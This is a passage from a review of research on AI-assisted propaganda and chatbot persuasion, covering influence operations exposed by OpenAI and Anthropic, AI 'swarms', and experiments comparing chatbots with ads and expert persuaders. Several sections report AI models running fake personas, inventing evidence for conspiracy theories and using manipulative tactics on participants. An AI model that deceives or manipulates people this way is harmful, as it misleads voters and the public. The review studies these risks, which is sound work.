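The study could easily have missed some kinds of effect. One percent of the sample is only 15 people, so most of the evidence on heavy exposure comes from a handful of users, who were probably firm Republicans. The study therefore offers little evidence of how the same posts would affect undecided voters. For nearly all the opinion questions, the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.2 SD, but most of the effects of China's new politics textbooks were smaller than that.

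The researchers did not assign the posts at random, and they knew only which posts appeared in people's feeds, not which ones people read. They also did not study Facebook, images and videos, or the hacking of politicians' emails. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been indirect, because the long debate about Russian interference gave Americans a reason to distrust their elections.

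### Propaganda written by a machine

The IRA needed people to write its posts. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) was the first good test of whether a language model could replace such writers. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that probably originated in Russia or Iran. For each one, they gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a sentence or two containing the article's main claim and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of the style. The model then wrote three new articles on each subject.

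In December 2021, researchers asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with claims from propaganda articles, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border. Among people who had read nothing on the subject, 24.4 percent agreed, compared with 47.4 percent of those who had read the original propaganda and 43.5 percent of those who had read a version written by GPT-3.

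With a little human help, the machine-written articles closed the gap. Two of the 18 failed to make the intended claim, and without them agreement was 45.6 percent. When the researchers also wrote better prompts and counted only the best of the three articles on each subject, agreement reached 52.7 percent, higher than for the original propaganda. That last figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best articles using the survey results, and some may have scored well by luck. A propagandist would also have to run a similar test to find the best articles.

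An effect of about 20 points is far larger than that of any American campaign advertisement. But most readers probably knew little about Saudi Arabia and the wall, and they answered the survey immediately after reading an article that asserted the claim, so the comparison between human and machine writing is more informative than the size of either effect. Since GPT-3 is very weak by current standards, writing quality is unlikely to limit propagandists today.

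*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when a real propaganda outlet began using AI. DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites, especially the far-right *Gateway Pundit* and the Russian state broadcaster RT. On 20 September it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a chosen slant. The researchers could date the change because the site accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one explaining that an article favoured Republicans and Trump, as instructed.

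The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site adopted a language model, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period. It also drew on more sources, because the model could translate Russian state media and add a cynical tone to mainstream American reports. The articles covered more international news, guns and crime, and the increase in guns and crime remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

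The researchers also report that a measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But they averaged the scores of individual articles, so the increase mainly shows that articles typically mixed more topics. The wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site covered a broader range of topics.

Researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the site adopted AI and ten from after. Both sets persuaded readers, and the small differences in persuasiveness and in how credible the site seemed were not statistically significant. AI had therefore raised output without an obvious loss of quality, although the operators may have changed other things at the same time.

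Publishing more articles does not necessarily bring more readers. Most of DC Weekly's content served to make the site look genuine, so that it could publish a dozen or so invented stories, mainly about Ukrainian corruption. One falsely reported that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

### What state-linked operators do with AI

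OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in the last two and a half years. Its reports give an unusually close view of how they work, because operators often describe their plans to the chatbot. They ask it for help with much more than propaganda. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT to write code that would log in to many social media accounts automatically, and to polish their work reports.

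Fake institutions have become more common in these reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators in Russia who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts about the institute but not the articles on its website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some of them attributed to the wrong experts.

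A second Russian operation worked through the Social Research Center in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. OpenAI found signs of a connection to a successor of the influence operations run by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who had financed the IRA.

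An Iranian operation disclosed in the same report used seven invented journalists. It used ChatGPT to improve their articles about the conflict between Iran and the United States and to draft emails offering them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made some of the work easier.

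The case closest to a government controlling its own people comes from China. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, February 2026) reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on operations against critics at home and abroad. The methods included running thousands of fake accounts and reporting dissidents' accounts to the platforms, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (MLex, 2026).

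Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a more ambitious system that collects people's social media data, profiles them and writes tailored messages for realistic fake accounts to post. The documents also refer to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan and to profiles of members of the US Congress. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University drew attention to them in August 2025. GoLaxy denied running such networks. Contractors have reason to exaggerate, and even if the documents are accurate, they show only what GoLaxy was building and offering, not whether it changed anyone's mind.

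### How far the operations spread

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts. A Category 2 operation either spreads on one platform or appears on several without spreading. In Category 3, real users pick it up on several platforms, and in Category 4, mainstream media repeat it. An operation reaches Category 5 when celebrities or other prominent people amplify it, and Category 6 when it leads to a policy change, another concrete action or a call for violence.

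Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) gives the earliest of these scores, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives the latest.

| OpenAI's report | Operation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | None above 2 |
| June 2026 | Chinese posts about technology and tariffs | 1 |
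| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Iranian social media comments | 2 |
| October 2026 | Iranian articles under false names | 4 |
| October 2026 | Russian front organisation in Latin America | 5 |

The highest score OpenAI has given has risen from 2 to 5, so some sceptical accounts are out of date. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls the operations "hilariously ineffective" and cites the 2024 scores as evidence. That description still fits fake accounts, some of whose operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

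AI does not seem to be the main reason for the higher scores. The Russian operators in Latin America mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. In one case, they claimed to have sent an email in the name of Lima's education authority, telling schools to hold events that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles hate. Peruvian and Polish media covered the story, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The operation required a good understanding of Polish and Ukrainian history, but only one short email.

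The Iranian case allows a more direct comparison because the same operators used the same chatbot for both articles and comments. The articles reached Category 4, and one of the outlets that ran them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The comments received few likes, views or replies. Across its 30 cases, OpenAI has also found that operations that get into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. An editor who accepts an article gives it an audience, which operators cannot get by having a chatbot write more comments.

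The scale measures how far a message spreads, so a high score doesn't mean the message persuaded anyone. The Polish politician's reaction counts as a success even if every reader already held the same opinion of Ukraine. The scores also depend on evidence that operators may have faked. In October 2024, OpenAI put Newstop Africa, a supposed news outlet, in Category 3, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organisations. OpenAI (2025) found that the partnerships were probably fake and that the outlet's main X account had 172 followers.

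### Swarms of artificial citizens

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of operations that would need far fewer people. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions. The agents work across platforms with little human oversight.

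The main danger they describe is a false consensus. Suppose a government wants people to accept a new tax. Its agents could join hundreds of local groups, spend months discussing football and schools, and then each mention in its own way that the tax seems fair. Agreement among a hundred unconnected people is reasonable evidence that an opinion is common, but readers can't tell when one operator controls all hundred accounts and their agreement is worth no more than a single opinion.

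Older covert campaigns posted the same text from many accounts. Repetition can make a claim seem truer, as *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains, but platforms can detect identical posts fairly easily. A language model can word each post differently, which may make the repetition harder to detect.

A false consensus could help a regime without changing anyone's private opinion, because it would encourage preference falsification among discontented people. Eady and colleagues could not have detected this effect, because they asked people about their own opinions, not about what they thought others believed. A government would also find a swarm easier to run at home than abroad. The IRA had to hide from Twitter, but China's government can order Chinese platforms to leave its accounts alone.

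The argument is weakest on reach, because a new account has no followers and people tend to ignore strangers. The IRA partly overcame this through retweets. By election day, 75 to 80 percent of exposures to foreign influence posts came from retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people had chosen to follow. But those retweets still circulated mainly among strong Republicans, and a swarm that blends into friendly communities might also reach mainly people who already agree with it.

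There is little evidence of swarms operating yet. In April 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic did not measure whether the personas changed anyone's opinion.

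*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still finds no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying the strategy, local knowledge and access to platforms, and AI supplying translation and volume. Small models that run on ordinary computers can already write political posts for invented personas cheaply, but nobody has tested these models in a real campaign.

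Their paper is about Africa, where only 36 percent of people used the internet in 2025 and radio is still the most widely used source of news. This limits how many people a swarm could reach directly. But those online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, so a false consensus could spread through radio programmes and conversations to people who have never seen the posts. By then, nobody would be able to check the accounts it came from.

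### Operations that nobody has caught

All this evidence comes from operations that somebody discovered. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models. An operator who downloads a model and runs it privately will not appear in its reports, and a government with its own capable models has little need for ChatGPT. Investigators also tend to catch careless operators, such as those who left the model's notes in DC Weekly's articles. The study of the IRA covers only the accounts that Twitter identified.

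OpenAI can sometimes see only part of an operation. It rated one operation a low Category 2 based on public posts, but had too little evidence to judge the operation's covert activity, which included deceiving people in private.

The record may also exaggerate the campaigns' success. Stories that spread widely attract fact-checkers, so investigators are more likely to discover an operation that reaches the newspapers than one that nobody reads. The Russian operators in Latin America also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI may want to show both that it catches dangerous users and that its product did not help them much.

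The operations most likely to be missing are therefore those that slowly change opinion within a community without producing a famous story. Polls put some limit on how large their effects could be. If a hidden campaign moved a country's opinion by ten points, pollsters would notice even if nobody knew the cause, but they could easily miss a one-point change or attribute it to something else.

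## Chatbots that argue with voters in controlled experiments

The covert campaigns that investigators have exposed mostly used AI to write posts and articles, but a chatbot can also argue with one person at a time and answer each objection. In 2025 and 2026, several large experiments measured how much such conversations change political opinions. The effects were larger than those of campaign advertisements, though how much larger depends on the comparison.

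### Conversations about candidates

The first experiment in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) took place before the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers asked 2,306 Americans to place themselves on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, chosen at random. The researchers instructed the chatbots to be respectful, rely on facts and fit their arguments to the person's stated political preferences.

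Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one. Each chatbot had the most effect on people who opposed its candidate. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the average shift was "not a huge effect".

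The share of people intending to vote for Harris also rose by 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share intending to vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points after they talked to the pro-Trump one. Among supporters of either candidate who were not already certain to vote, talking to their own side's chatbot instead of the other side's raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4 to 5 points.

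Lin and colleagues found larger effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In Canada, people who talked to a chatbot for Mark Carney ended up 10.0 points apart from people who talked to one for Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, where the chatbots argued for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki, the gap was 9.9 points. Since the two chatbots in each country argued for opposing candidates, each may have moved the average participant by only about half the gap, or about 5 points in Canada and Poland and 1.5 points in the United States.

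The largest effects came from an experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts, where voters were about to decide whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among people without a strong opinion, those who talked to a chatbot in favour of legalisation ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one against it. Strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more supportive than a control group.

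Campaign contact also has more effect in ballot measure campaigns than in general elections, probably because voters know less about ballot measures. But the experiments also differed in their samples and AI models, so familiarity may not explain all of the difference.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that *Nature* published alongside the study, reports that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries and with different AI models. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have uneven knowledge of the two sides. AI also did the fact-checking, so its bias could explain part of the gap, although its ratings agreed well with those of human fact-checkers.

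Lin and colleagues classified the chatbots' arguments into 27 strategies and found that supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, a referee objected that this was only a correlation. The Canadian and Polish experiments provide better evidence, because the researchers randomly instructed some chatbots not to use facts or evidence. This instruction reduced the gap between the rival chatbots from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

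### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested many more ways of making a chatbot persuasive. A total of 76,977 British adults talked to 19 AI models about 707 political positions, on subjects from healthcare to national security. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

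The researchers first tested whether conversation adds to persuasion by having some participants read a 200-word message written by the same AI model instead. Conversation changed opinions by 2.9 points more than the message with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and by 3.6 points more with its successor, GPT-4.5. The researchers report these advantages as 41 and 52 percent, though for GPT-4o, adding 2.9 points to the message's 6.1 is an increase of about 48 percent. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, so a 9-point shift would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points.

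*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), however, found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This study was much smaller, so it could more easily have missed a difference of 3 points.

The table shows how many percentage points each change to the chatbot added to its effect. For comparison, the average conversation in the study moved opinions by 9.4 points.

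| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| Further training on successful conversations (open models) | 0.3, not significant |
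| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Bigger models were more persuasive on average, but size mattered less than post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed only in post-training, but the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundred times as much computing power.

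The researchers also did their own post-training, using more than 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of an open model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, similar to the effect of the older GPT-4o. A government or party without access to the leading companies' models could therefore build a persuasive chatbot if it had enough conversations to train on.

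### The small role of personalisation

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a chatbot's arguments added only 0.4 points to their persuasive effect on average. They tried three methods, none of which added more than 1 point. They gave the chatbot the participant's initial opinion and reasons for it, trained it on data that included people's age, gender and politics, and gave the reward model the same kind of information. Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy claimed to have targeted voters using their Facebook data, many people have feared that AI would tailor propaganda to each person's weaknesses.

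Other studies have also found that personalisation plays a small role in persuasion. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to the reader. In the Polish experiment by Lin and colleagues, chatbots that did not personalise their arguments were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

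Tailoring can help only if different people respond to different arguments, and the results suggest that people mostly respond to the same ones. A chatbot also adapts to the person whenever it answers an objection, so a profile may add little. Profiling systems like the one GoLaxy was developing therefore look less useful for persuasion, although a government could still use profiles to find its critics.

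### Many claims, delivered quickly

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the chatbots one of eight instructions. The most effective was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to imitate the canvassers who listened and exchanged stories, moved opinions less than the simple instruction did.

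This is the opposite of what happened in door-to-door canvassing in the United States, where stories but not arguments changed people's views of immigrants. The researchers suggest that people may find an AI less empathetic than a person. A story about an immigrant friend also means less from a chatbot because it has no real friend to describe.

"The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" proposes that chatbots persuade mainly by delivering a lot of relevant information quickly. To test this, the researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions given to the chatbots, each additional claim went with an extra 0.3 points of opinion change. When told to use facts, the newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Differences in the number of claims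 accounted for 44 percent of the variation in effects across all the versions tested.

The mechanism is plausible and fits the evidence that voters respond most to messages that contain new information. But the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a chatbot sound more confident or expert, and some of the effect attributed to the number of claims would then come from how the chatbot sounds.

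The more persuasive versions were usually less accurate. An AI fact-checker whose ratings closely matched those of professionals rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was instructed to use facts. It also made more inaccurate claims than the older one.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. More likely, a chatbot that produces as many supporting claims as it can runs short of true ones and adds false ones.

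The researchers estimated the effect of a chatbot that combined the most persuasive model, instruction, post-training and personalisation. It would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed with its position. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

### A direct comparison with advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) showed advertisements to a comparable group of participants, which neither Lin and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues did. Their paper, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reports two experiments with 19,145 American participants in total. In the first, in August 2025, they randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot, watch a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot and the advertisement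 both argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents.

The chatbots raised the share of people who supported this policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for the advertisement. These figures look large beside those from the British study partly because the researchers counted only whether people supported the policy. Someone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "agree" counts as a new supporter, even though their opinion may have changed only a little.

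The chatbots were therefore about one and a half times as effective as the advertisement, not four times. They also had more time to persuade. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, several times what an advertisement can fit into a minute, and the participant wrote 68. The advertisement may have been at least as persuasive per minute of the participant's attention.

Chen and colleagues planned a second comparison, with chatbots and an advertisement arguing against a $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so they used the advertisement's effect from an earlier experiment. After adjusting for differences between the two samples, they estimate an effect of 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbots. This comparison is less reliable because the adjustment can't account for everything that changed between the experiments.

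A later experiment in November 2025 used newer models, which argued against whatever view the participant already held. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinions by 18.7 points on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 by 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 by 11.8. The ranking was similar in the first experiment, although the margins of error for these averages are wide. The chatbots were more effective when arguing for the liberal position than for the conservative one, but the two groups of participants started with opposite views, so one group may have been easier to persuade.

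Chen and colleagues also tested the fact-heavy instruction used by Hackenburg and colleagues, and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude and Grok somewhat, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 points. In the 4,790 of the conversations that they analysed, citing sources and numbers had almost no relation to opinion change. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest relation, and GPT-5 did this most when it was not told to focus on facts.

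That analysis is weak evidence about what persuades people, because a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only after someone has started to agree. The randomised comparison of the instructions is much stronger evidence, and it suggests that telling a model to use more facts does not work for every model. This may be because some newer models already provide plenty of facts and drop other effective methods when told to provide more.

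This does not refute the Canadian and Polish results, which came from barring chatbots from using facts. Chen and colleagues reply that such a ban might make a chatbot worse in other ways too. That is possible, but the effects fell so much that facts probably do matter. Chatbots seem to need some evidence to persuade people, but adding more has a less predictable effect.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

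If people can recognise good evidence, a chatbot should persuade them more easily of true claims than of false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. A chatbot then argued either for or against it. An AI fact-checker judged about 91 percent of the theories false.

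For the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all of GPT-4o's safeguards. Arguing for the conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results, and it complied with instructions to promote the theory 97 percent of the time.

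Chatbots caused large changes in belief more often when they argued against a conspiracy theory than when they argued for one, a difference that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory still made many people somewhat more open to it.

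The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate arguments. GPT-4o still lowered belief by 11.0 points when told to argue against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when told to argue for one. This was partly because it failed to argue for the theory in 15 percent of the conversations, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was about a third smaller than without the instruction.

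So a chatbot can mislead people without saying much that is false. It can select facts, leave out their context and arrange them to imply a false conclusion. This matters for propaganda because fact-checkers can't easily object to a true statement. The governments in Lippmann's example misled people in the same way by spreading out the announcement of their war losses.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested four models with their ordinary safeguards and told them they could invent evidence. When promoting a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. The share of false claims was 41 percent for Claude, 82 percent for Grok and 89 percent for Gemini. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and lowered belief by 14.0 points. A developer can therefore build a model that resists such instructions, but a government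 that trains its own model has no reason to.

The fourth experiment also asked participants to write a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. Among participants who heard arguments against their theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. The three models that promoted theories raised that share by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation. In a dictatorship, contradicting the government may be the greater risk, so the same caution could make people more willing to share the government's falsehoods.

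### What the experiments have in common

In these studies, as in most survey experiments, researchers paid people to take part. The British participants chose to continue after they had earned their fee, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting, although they had already set aside time for a survey. The same referee of Lin and colleagues' paper pointed out that people willing to spend several minutes with a chatbot may also be more open to its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues think the main limit on AI's influence may be the difficulty of getting people to hold long political conversations with it outside surveys. The first eight-week field test, which found almost no effect, supports this view.

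In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could bias the results in either direction. Some people may have resisted because they had been warned, while others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that the second effect is not a serious problem in online experiments.

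Another experiment suggests that a chatbot can change people's opinions without trying to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 British adults considered whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers told some of the chatbots to hold one of the two positions, but not to persuade the participant, and opinions moved towards whichever position the chatbot held. Opinions also moved in the feminist direction when the chatbot had no assigned position. The chatbot flattered nearly everyone, but the flattery was not associated with any change of opinion.

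Most of the results come from questions that participants answered immediately after the conversation. One participant in the conspiracy experiments initially put the chance that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour at 49 percent. That estimate rose to 99 percent after GPT-4o argued for the theory, then fell to 10 percent after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Someone whose answers move this far in one sitting probably doesn't have a settled belief at any point. The follow-ups a month later are better evidence of real change, and the effect in them was less than half its original size.

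Nobody argued against the chatbots during the conversations, and the researchers measured opinions before participants could discuss the subject with friends or read a reply. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments show how much this could matter. In the first experiment, participants who had heard arguments for their theory believed it 5.8 points less than at the start after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. An ordinary political opponent would be less effective, because the researchers also told participants that the first chatbot had misled them. But a government that decides which chatbots its citizens can use could keep them from hearing any rebuttal.

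## Chatbots against professional persuaders, and from opinion to action

Parties and governments can already hire people to persuade others in conversation, so whether a chatbot adds to their power depends partly on how it compares with those people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled, well-paid human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with British participants.

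### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers randomly matched each participant with a human or an AI and did not say which. Half of the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuading models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them to supply facts, the instruction that had worked best in the team's earlier research.

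To find out whether some ordinary people have a talent for persuasion, the researchers held a three-week knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 87 of the best went on to compete with the AI. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions, picking those they expected to argue best. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

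The best persuaders in each of these three groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how persuasive they were compared with the AI. The canvassers earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
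| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's smallest lead, over the debaters, has a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1, so chance cannot plausibly explain it. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater, and none was higher than the AI's average. Among participants who opposed the position at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent in the human groups.

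Canvassers normally work face to face, so they may have been much less persuasive when typing. Stories had worked better than arguments for American canvassers, but here conversations in which the human relied mainly on stories, values or listening were no more persuasive than those that relied on facts. The persuaders chose their own approach, though, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

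Everyone in the study was also talking to a stranger, so none of the persuaders had the advantage of a party official who has known a family for years. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships and holding the attention of a mass audience. By that standard, he places current AI between the median person and the median professional, mainly because its real-world effects seem much smaller than the experiments suggest.

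### When the AI had to slow down

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. They were still 4.1 points behind the AI in the same experiment.

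The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. In the first experiment, debaters had averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the new limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

When limited to shorter messages, the AI only matched the debaters, even though it took more turns per conversation (6.4 compared with their 4.7). Some of its lead should have survived if it had come from a more powerful kind of rhetoric. The limit mostly reduced how much information the AI gave. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell about twice as far as their ratings of how well it understood them. Across all the groups of humans and versions of the AI, those that made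 more claims persuaded more. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human made no clear difference.

The experiment limited length and speed together, so it does not show which matters more. It also does not show why extra claims help. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Participants were poor at judging the claims themselves, and were hardly more likely to think their persuader had lied when a larger share of its claims were false.

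On political subjects, manipulative tactics seem to add little. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind told some chatbots to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In discussions of public policy, these chatbots used such tactics in 30 percent of their replies, compared with 9 percent for chatbots given the same goal without that instruction. The extra manipulation did not make the chatbots significantly more persuasive on policy, although it increased some of their effects in conversations about investments and health supplements.

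If the AI's advantage comes from how much it can say, the advantage should shrink in speech. Reading a 294-word reply aloud takes about two minutes, so an AI on the telephone could not deliver facts much faster than a person. Humans could also narrow the gap in text. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while they waited for an answer. A campaign office with a file of prepared replies would be faster than the debaters.

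Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. To keep the full effect, a regime would presumably have to keep its citizens talking to the chatbot, but nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect.

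### Petitions and donations

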